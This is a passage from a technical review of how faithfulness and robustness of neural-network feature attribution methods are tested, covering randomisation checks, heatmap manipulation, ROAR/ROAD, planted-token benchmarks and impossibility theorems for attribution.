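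Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image determines the label. In one task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side in random order. One picture, such as an espresso, came from a group of five classes, and its class was always the label. The other, such as a baboon, came from a different group. A ResNet18 trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. In the published examples, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network.

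Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed test reflects a combination of method, network and task, not a general insensitivity to the weights. But the evidence from the paired pictures is a few example maps. Most users have ordinary photographs of one central object, and on these guided backpropagation may still produce much the same map for a trained and a random network, which makes it a poor tool for finding network faults.

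Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue more broadly against using the randomisation test to rank methods. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the patches with the highest attribution and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomisation test.

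One reason for the disagreement is that the randomisation test rewards noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are grainy, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may come from this noise.

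Randomising the top layers also leaves the trained lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, one group ten times as strong as the other, and the strong group's total contribution is positive. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weak group's contribution will match it under random weights only about 3% of the time.

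In residual networks, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated clearly with their original values. The network's behaviour had changed little, so a faithful attribution map should also have changed little.

A moderate correlation between attributions before and after a network's weights are randomised doesn't prove that the attribution method ignores the weights. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports rank correlations with the original attributions after the last layer of a network was randomised. The correlation was 0.30 for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients. It was highest, at 0.49, for removing one feature at a time, even though that method measures the network's response directly and so must depend on the weights.

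Several of Binder's co-authors helped to invent LRP, which benefits from their argument, and they concede that blurring patches is also an imperfect test. But they accept that a method should respond to randomisation, and object only to ranking the methods that do. On this view, the 2018 results are still a good reason to distrust guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, but don't show that the plain gradient is better than Integrated Gradients.

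Later versions change what the test randomises or measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists randomising layers from the bottom up alongside the original top-down order. Binder and colleagues thought the bottom-up order might work better because it removes strong activations that otherwise survive. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) applies both tests to methods that also estimate the attribution's uncertainty, which should rise as the weights become random.

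### The same prediction with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the opposite requirement, that the map stay the same when the prediction does. They changed each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, in 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. The altered photographs looked the same to people, and the network still gave them the same class with about the same confidence.

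After random changes of this size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution stayed in the top 1,000, whether the method was the gradient, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. The maps kept their overall shape, so many of these pixels may have been replaced by their neighbours. Changes chosen to move the map had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the attribution from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it was still vulnerable.

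Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a photograph can be altered to make its heatmap look like almost any picture, while the network's output barely changes. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a cat, and another photograph so that its heatmap spelled out a sentence saying that the heatmap had been manipulated. They tested six methods, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, on 100 photographs each with VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's whole output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

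Guided backpropagation thus met neither condition. Its maps for ordinary images hardly changed when the network lost everything it had learned, but changed completely after an invisible alteration to the photograph.

Deliberate manipulation matters to users when the person supplying the image has a stake in the explanation, as in a dispute over a medical diagnosis. The results with random changes matter more widely because sensor noise also alters pixel values slightly.

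### Why a small change can move the map so far

A gradient changes quickly where the score curves sharply. To a first approximation,

$$\nabla F(x + \delta) - \nabla F(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so no change to the input affects the gradient. A ReLU network has bends instead of smooth curves, and the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows what happens at one. At the input $(1,\ 1.01)$ the gradient is $(0, 1)$, and at $(1.01,\ 1)$ it is $(1, 0)$. Both inputs score 1.01, yet all the credit has moved from one feature to the other. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients reverses too, as it does for $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

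Dombrowski and colleagues express this geometrically. Inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. In the example the surface is a line with a right-angled corner, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees there. Their theorem replaces each ReLU with a smooth version,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $q$ with the same score, let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. Then

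$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, q) \le \beta C\, d(p, q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that area, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. Sharper bends therefore allow larger changes in the map. Two photographs can also look nearly identical and still be far apart along a strongly curved surface.

The number of pixels matters as well, because many invisible changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues' analysis implies that, for a single unit whose weight vector has a fixed length, the greatest possible effect of these changes can grow with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and the square root of that is about 388. As this argument predicts, they found the maps of small CIFAR-10 images harder to manipulate, though they also used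 a different network for those images.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't blame the attribution methods. A gradient map shows how the score responds to tiny changes to a particular input, so it can be correct for both photographs even when the two maps look nothing alike. On this view the network's behaviour did change, because "behaviour" includes its response to small changes as well as its output. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but people usually read a heatmap as the reason for a prediction, and a reason that changes with invisible noise is of little use to them.

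### Adding the same function to every logit

Logit maps can change even when no prediction changes on any image, which is why Srinivas and Fleuret argue against explaining logits. A function $g(x)$ added to every logit cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{z_c}}{e^g \sum_i e^{z_i}} = p_c.$$

Suppose a two-class network has a cat logit of $2x_1$ and a dog logit of $x_2$. Adding $g = 5x_3 - 2x_1$ to both turns the cat logit into $5x_3$ and the dog logit into $x_2 - 2x_1 + 5x_3$. The gradient of the cat logit changes from $(2, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 5)$. The map now highlights only $x_3$, which does not affect the prediction, and omits $x_1$, which does.

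Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Its implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the two cat logits are different functions even though the networks always output the same probabilities. Explaining either the probability or the difference between the logits, which is $2x_1 - x_2$ in both networks, avoids the problem. This matters most when the person who wants the explanation doesn't trust whoever built the network.

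### Smoother networks and more stable training

Because the bound on the gradient map shrinks as $\beta$ decreases, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest replacing the ReLUs with softplus units to compute the explanation and using the original network for predictions. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well. On manipulated photographs, lowering $\beta$ brought back the original map for all six methods. Maps computed this way were also much harder to manipulate directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 forward and backward passes instead of one.

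However, the map then describes the smoothed function instead of the original. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If we replace the ReLU with a softplus unit with $\beta = 1$, moving from $(1,\ 1.01)$ to $(1.01,\ 1)$ changes the gradient only from about $(0.498,\ 0.502)$ to $(0.502,\ 0.498)$. But the smoothed score is 1.70 instead of 1.01, and the map gives $x_1$ almost half the credit at the first input, where a very small change in $x_1$ has no effect on the real score.

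Training the network with smooth units avoids this mismatch. Ghorbani and colleagues did so with their CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy stayed at 73%. This suggests that smooth units need not reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence about more accurate networks.

*Attribution-robust training* targets the maps themselves. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss $L$, for example

$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \lVert A(x + \delta) - A(x) \rVert,$$

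where $A$ is the attribution and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The training program has to look for the worst small change $\delta$ to every image. If the search takes 10 steps and $A$ is Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, each image needs at least 500 gradients where ordinary training needs one. The penalty can also conflict with accuracy. A linear model has a perfectly stable gradient, so a strong penalty on changes in the gradient pushes the network towards a linear function, which may be too simple for the task. And the method requires retraining, so it can't make the maps of an existing model more stable.

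### Tests on transformers

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the randomisation test on HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable. HiT's saliency maps had little in common with the originals after its layers were randomised, so they passed the test. These maps are HiT's own, so the result doesn't carry over to Integrated Gradients on an ordinary transformer.

Two comparisons from 2026 gave opposite results on the stability of maps. Integrated Gradients was less stable on a vision transformer than on a residual network in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, but more stable on the transformer in Myana and colleagues' tests, where ERIG was more stable than Integrated Gradients. Myana and colleagues changed the photographs at random, which is a much weaker test than the deliberate changes of 2017 and 2019, so a good score on it is little evidence of resistance to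 manipulation.

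## How is faithfulness measured, and what do the measurements show?

Randomising the weights shows whether a heatmap depends on the network at all, but not whether it highlights the features the network uses. Most tests for the latter remove features and measure how the network's score changes. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that a poor result may come from the attribution, the network or the altered images. Researchers have since tried to separate these causes by retraining the network on altered images, choosing less conspicuous replacements for the removed pixels, and building tasks whose correct attributions they know in advance.

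### A deletion curve with two features

Suppose a network recognises a cat by its white paw and its black pupil. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $x_1$ is the brightness of the paw and $x_2$ that of the pupil, and the score is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x_2).$$

In the photograph $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the score is 1. One heatmap ranks the paw first and another ranks the pupil first. A deletion test paints the features black in the order each heatmap ranks them. Painting the paw lowers the score to 0.5, but painting the pupil changes nothing, because it is already black. The table shows the scores before the test and after each removal, with the area under the curve (smaller is better) in brackets.

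| Replacement | Paw first | Pupil first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, 0.5, 0.5 (0.625) | 1, 1, 0.5 (0.875) |
| White | 1, 1, 0.5 (0.875) | 1, 0.5, 0.5 (0.625) |
| Mid-grey | 1, 0.75, 0.5 (0.75) | 1, 0.75, 0.5 (0.75) |

This network relies equally on the paw and the pupil. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 to the paw and 0 to the pupil, and with a white baseline it does the reverse. Each heatmap scores better when the test paints over pixels in the same colour as its baseline.

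Papers still differ in their choice of replacement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a common version in which insertion starts from a blurred photograph while deletion sets pixels to zero. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs its tests with two different replacements, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, the mean colour and a blurred copy. Averaging reduces the effect of a lucky match, but it doesn't make the altered images more natural. In the example, averaging over black and white correctly gives both heatmaps 0.75.

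Besides the replacement, the size of the removed pieces also matters, as does the choice between tracking the predicted class and the true one, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans. Insertion and deletion can also rank methods differently. In tests on networks that label regions of an image, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tended to favour broader heatmaps, and advised against ranking methods by insertion alone. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a benchmark, Meta-Rank, that evaluates methods across several settings.

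### ROAR: remove and retrain

If the altered images are the problem, one solution is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test under the name *ROAR*, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour of the data set.
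3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, because the new network can't learn from information that is no longer there.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the initial drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

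Hooker and colleagues used an artificial data set to confirm that removing features without retraining the model can mislead an evaluator. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and they removed those four last, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

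They then tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each altered data set. The table shows accuracy on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, with 90% of the pixels removed. A network trained on intact photographs scored 66.65%.

| Ranking | Accuracy in % (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 56.08 |
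| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 |

The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal, and SmoothGrad did worse still. *SmoothGrad-Squared* and *VarGrad* clearly did best. Like SmoothGrad, both use gradients of noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The pattern was similar on ImageNet and on Food 101, a set of food photographs.

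Part of this failure comes from how the test ranked pixels. It sorted them by signed value, so those with strongly negative attributions came last and stayed in the picture. Those pixels may well lie on the bird too, which would help explain why accuracy barely fell after SmoothGrad chose 90% of the pixels to remove. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, the three basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better. They also ran Integrated Gradients with only 25 steps. Still, a slight advantage over random removal is a poor result for methods that use the trained network.

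Two other studies found the same weakness on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% were gone, while Grad-CAM did well. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports that Grad-CAM did well and Integrated Gradients did poorly, and notes that satisfying completeness and sensitivity did not help Integrated Gradients find the important pixels.

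### What retraining measures instead

The main objection to ROAR is that its final measurement uses a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the test therefore reveals more about which features are informative in the data set than about a particular network. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the original network uses only $x_1$. A correct attribution ranks $x_1$ first. When $x_1$ is removed, the retrained network learns to use $x_2$, so accuracy stays the same and the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and test several levels of removal partly for this reason. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too.

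The retrained network can also learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the label is the side of the picture an object is on. A good heatmap removes the object, but the position of the hole still reveals the label, so accuracy stays high and the heatmap gets a bad score. To measure this leak on CIFAR-10, they trained a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels are missing but contain no pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

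The shape of the removed area affects the score even when it is chosen without using the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total area, on another set of bird photographs. With half of each picture removed, the retrained networks scored 71% for random pixels and 28% for a rectangle. With 90% removed, they scored 62% and 5%. Removing random pixels does less damage because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, which doesn't work when the whole bird is missing.

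A random rectangle thus scores about the same as VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared without using any network. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of what they remove, although the two experiments used different bird photographs.

Song and colleagues also blurred existing heatmaps with a filter that had no access to the network or the image. The blurred heatmap got a better ROAR score than the original in 76 of 81 comparisons. They prove that such a filter can't add information about the network, and conclude that a better score is not in itself evidence of a more informative heatmap. That conclusion is correct, but blurring may still do more than exploit the test. Averaging neighbouring pixels can cancel noise and so make the ranking more accurate,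 even though the heatmap contains less information in total. The result with random rectangles is better evidence of a bias in the test, because they contain no signal to recover.

### ROAD: a less visible replacement

Rong and colleagues designed *ROAD*, for RemOve And Debias, to hide the holes well enough that retraining becomes unnecessary. The original network stays as it is. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

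$$x_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{6} \sum_{\text{direct}} x_j + \tfrac{1}{12} \sum_{\text{diagonal}} x_j + \text{noise}.$$

If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. A small amount of noise prevents a network from detecting the averages.

To check the evaluation method, Rong and colleagues used it to rank eight versions of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation on CIFAR-10, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. A consistent test should rank the versions similarly in both orders. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels and the network was not retrained, the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.01. When averages of neighbouring pixels replaced them, it was 0.58. Retraining then made little difference, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the rankings from retrained and original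 networks. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

The new replacement also changed the ranking of the methods. When the retraining test removed the most important pixels first and replaced them with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four. With neighbour averages it ranked first, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, the squared version and the variance version. In Hooker and colleagues' tests on larger photographs, the squared and variance versions had done far better than plain Integrated Gradients.

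Consistency between the two orders is an improvement, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is right. Averaging the surrounding pixels works well for scattered gaps, but it fills a large gap with a smooth patch that few photographs contain. Like ROAR, ROAD also tends to give smooth heatmaps better scores. Blurring the heatmaps with the same filter improved ROAD scores in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

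### Tests with a known answer

A different approach is to arrange matters so that the correct attribution is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial clues in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They invented tokens that appear in no real text, inserted them into copies of some training examples, and set the labels of those copies by one of three rules:

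- **Single token.** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** These tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

On test texts that all contained a planted clue, networks trained on the modified data were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. The networks trained on the modified data had therefore learned the rules, so the planted tokens must decide their predictions, and a faithful attribution should rank those tokens first.

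The score is the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked tokens, counting only the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the other rules. The table gives averages over three data sets and three rules for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Integrated Gradients explains the logit here, and its third baseline is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

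| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm of each token's vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the simplest method found nearly every planted token, while Integrated Gradients missed many. Integrated Gradients did better than the simplest method on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Using ten times as many steps hardly improved Integrated Gradients, so numerical error was not the main reason it missed tokens.

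Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had identical scores on BERT in all nine combinations. LayerNorm may explain this, because BERT normalises its embeddings before the first attention layer, which removes differences in vector length. Shrinking the embeddings towards zero may therefore barely change the input to the rest of the network, in which case the path would add no new information. A path towards the mask token also changes the direction of the vectors.

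A planted token is easy to identify because it decides the label alone or with one other token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests attribution methods by removing tokens from the input of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more recent language model. When the answer depended on a single passage, several existing methods were competitive with the paper's own. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, all the competing methods, including Integrated Gradients, did much worse. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the leading method, but it suggests that success with planted tokens may not carry over to more diffuse evidence.

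In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness measures for images. They placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help a network identify the shape, and the correct heatmap is the shape itself. They ran ten attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and LIME, on four networks that were about 99% accurate, and calculated how well each faithfulness measure tracked the similarity between heatmap and shape.

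The worst measure was *Average Drop*, which multiplies the photograph by the heatmap and measures how much the network's confidence falls. An uninformative heatmap can easily score well on it. On ImageNet photographs, a heatmap with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two scored about as well as real ones, presumably because the network still recognises a photograph at half brightness. ROAD gave this heatmap a low score. It also agreed with the known answers better than Average Drop did, both on the shapes and on FunnyBirds' artificial birds.

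A new measure that combines ROAD with rewards for compact and self-consistent heatmaps did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on the birds. Many of the shapes are small, so a reward for compactness suits that data set. The known answer is also uncertain, because a network might tell a triangle from a circle by its corners alone. A faithful heatmap would then mark only the corners and lose points for leaving out the rest of the shape.

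This uncertainty affects any network that learns from data, because different networks can reach the same accuracy using different features. In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues avoid it in their tests on tabular data by setting the networks' weights by hand, but these networks are much simpler than the ones people want to explain.

### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Bastings and colleagues compare the scores that four methods give the word "eastwood" in a film review, all for the same BERT prediction. The gradient norm gives it the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer checking whether the network relies on actors' names could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the method.

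Krishna and colleagues called this the *disagreement problem* in 2022. They measured how many top features the methods shared and whether those features' ranks and signs matched, and found that popular methods often disagreed on tabular, text and image data. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements at work, and many settled them with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

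Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju offered an explanation in the same year, showing that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the network with a simple linear model near the input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the fit. The saturation function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 1.2$ illustrates the effect of these differences.

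| Method | Inputs it uses | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Only the immediate surroundings of 1.2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.3$ | Mostly between 0.6 and 1.8 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | The whole line from 0 to 1.2 | 0.83 |

Each slope is correct for the inputs used to compute it. Han and colleagues prove that no method can be best for every choice of nearby inputs, and recommend choosing the method whose inputs match the question. Removal tests also depend on a choice of inputs. A deletion test makes large changes to the input, so it should suit methods that approximate the network over large changes. A plain gradient can fail this test even when it describes small changes perfectly.

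This accounts for much of the disagreement, but some disagreements are errors. If two runs of Integrated Gradients with different numbers of steps disagree, at least one is inaccurate, because both approximate the same integral. The result also doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose altered gradients don't fit the network over any set of inputs.

### Which rankings hold across tests

The best-known gradient methods rank differently from test to test. The plain gradient did slightly better than Integrated Gradients in ROAR on bird photographs and much better on BERT, but worse on the LSTM. SmoothGrad did badly in ROAR and in Myana and colleagues' insertion tests, yet averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the input gave the best results of four versions in ROAD. LIME found more planted tokens than Integrated Gradients did on BERT, but *Noiser* ranked Integrated Gradients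 well above LIME on language models.

Grad-CAM has the most consistent record on convolutional networks. Its heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomised, it did well in both ROAR studies on CIFAR-10, and it usually located the object in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark. However, ROAR and location tests both favour smooth heatmaps, so Grad-CAM may be less faithful than these results suggest.

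The size of an attribution is usually a better guide to which features matter than its signed value. In ROAR, squaring the attributions improved all three basic methods. On BERT, selecting tokens by the norm of their gradients recovered 98% of the planted tokens, while selecting them by the average of the gradient's entries recovered about 42%.

For BERT and similar models, using the mask token instead of padding as the baseline also improved Integrated Gradients. It did so in eight of the nine combinations that Bastings and colleagues tested with planted tokens, and in all nine that Enguehard tested by removing tokens.

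## What can a user conclude from an attribution?

People usually compute an attribution to answer another question, such as how the score would change if part of the input changed. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would change the decision, and a developer may want to know whether a network would still recognise a horse without the photographer's watermark. An attribution doesn't give this answer directly. The user has to infer it, and the inference can be wrong even when the attribution is numerically exact.

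### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this inference as a hypothesis test. The user asks a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature by up to 0.5 would raise the score. A rule turns the attribution into an answer, for example "yes" whenever the feature's attribution is positive. The rule's *sensitivity* is the probability that it answers "yes" when "yes" is correct, and its *specificity* is the probability that it answers "no" when "no" is correct. Each is the lowest such probability across all the models under consideration.

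Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear, every rule satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

No rule based on such attributions is therefore guaranteed to do better than guessing. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

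The proof requires models that can behave one way near the input and another way far from it, as neural networks easily can. It also requires the baseline to lie outside the region the user asks about. If the user instead asked how much higher the score is at the input than at the baseline, the sum of the attributions would give the exact answer, by completeness.

A one-feature example shows why a local question is different. The input is $x = 2$, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether the score rises as $x$ goes from 2 to 2.5. The table gives the scores of three models, and each score changes linearly between the listed points.

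| Model | Score at 0 | at 1.5 | at 2 | at 2.5 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |

With only one feature, completeness means that its attribution must equal the score at 2 minus the score at 0. Models A and B make the same prediction and get the same attribution, but raising the feature raises the score in A and lowers it in B. Models A and C are identical between 1.5 and 2.5, but their attributions have opposite signs because they differ at the baseline. So a positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the score.

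### How the proof works with many features

For Integrated Gradients, the same trick works on each feature separately. Take any model $F$ and add a function $g_i$ that depends only on feature $i$. Let $g_i$ be zero as long as the feature stays within $\delta$ of its input value, and let it rise or fall outside that range. By linearity, the attribution of the sum is the attribution of $F$ plus that of $g_i$. The dummy axiom and completeness give the whole change in $g_i$ to feature $i$, so

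$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F + g_i) = \mathrm{IG}_i(F) + g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i) = \mathrm{IG}_i(F) - g_i(x'_i).$$

Since $g_i(x'_i)$ can be any number, so can the new attribution. Doing this for every feature produces a model that behaves exactly like $F$ near the input but has whatever attributions we choose, except for features too close to their baseline values. A feature that equals its baseline value has zero attribution in every model, so the user learns nothing about the model from that zero.

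Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for one model and "no" for another, and we adjust both models, without changing those answers, until their attributions are identical. Any rule based on the attributions must then answer "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity is at most $1 - p$.

This theorem shows that a method that satisfies completeness and linearity isn't guaranteed to give a correct answer about the model's behaviour near the input. Two papers from 2026 overstate the result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says it rules out having both properties together, but Integrated Gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey (2026) present it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

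### Ordinary networks and single pixels

The models in the proof are constructed to make attributions misleading, and training might never produce anything like them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, then tried to answer two kinds of question from the attributions. On the images, every method they tested performed close to chance, including the plain gradient and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover because neither is complete in general.

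These results are a good reason not to read the sign of a single pixel's attribution as a prediction about that pixel. They are weaker evidence about how well heatmaps work in normal use. Changing one pixel hardly affects the score, so any method will have difficulty predicting the direction of the effect. Someone who wants to know whether the network used the ear or the wallpaper adds up the attributions of thousands of pixels, and many of the errors may cancel. The networks were also small, so the experiments don't show how the methods would do on larger ones.

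*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the question precisely and answering it by running the model on altered inputs. In the example with one feature, one extra query at 2.5 distinguishes model A from model B. For questions about one feature or one region, this takes less compute than Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and needs no gradients.

The number of queries grows quickly with the number of features a question covers at once. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels that takes about 20,000 queries. A similar calculation shows why so many are needed. Suppose the score drops only if each of ten pixels lies in a particular 40% of its range. A random combination of pixel values meets this condition with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500, so finding one with 90% probability takes about 22,000 queries. With 20 pixels, it would take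 more than 200 million. Direct queries therefore suit narrow questions, and an attribution can help by suggesting which narrow question to ask.

Attributions are also limited as a guide to *recourse*, a change that would get someone a different decision. Suppose the score is $|x|$, an applicant succeeds if it reaches 1, and nobody can change $x$ by more than 1. An applicant at $x = 0.1$ can succeed only by raising $x$, and one at $x = -0.1$ only by lowering it. For its sign to show which way to change $x$, an attribution must be positive for the first applicant and negative for the second. If it is also stable, meaning it changes only gradually with $x$, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it shows no direction even though a change would work. Therefore, no attribution method can always give useful advice about recourse and always be stable.

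### What a gradient reveals about nearby inputs

The plain gradient does distinguish model A from model B, because it gives the slope at the input. But the slope at one point gives little information about the effect of a noticeable change in the input unless the model is known to be smooth. As in the SmoothGrad example, a ripple that barely affects the score can completely change the slope.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this observation into a general theory. They start with all the functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows, and keep those with the observed prediction. The explanation then rules out some of the rest. They call an explanation *informative* only if the remaining set is less complex,

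$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}),$$

where Rad is the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough, because others that are almost identical may remain.

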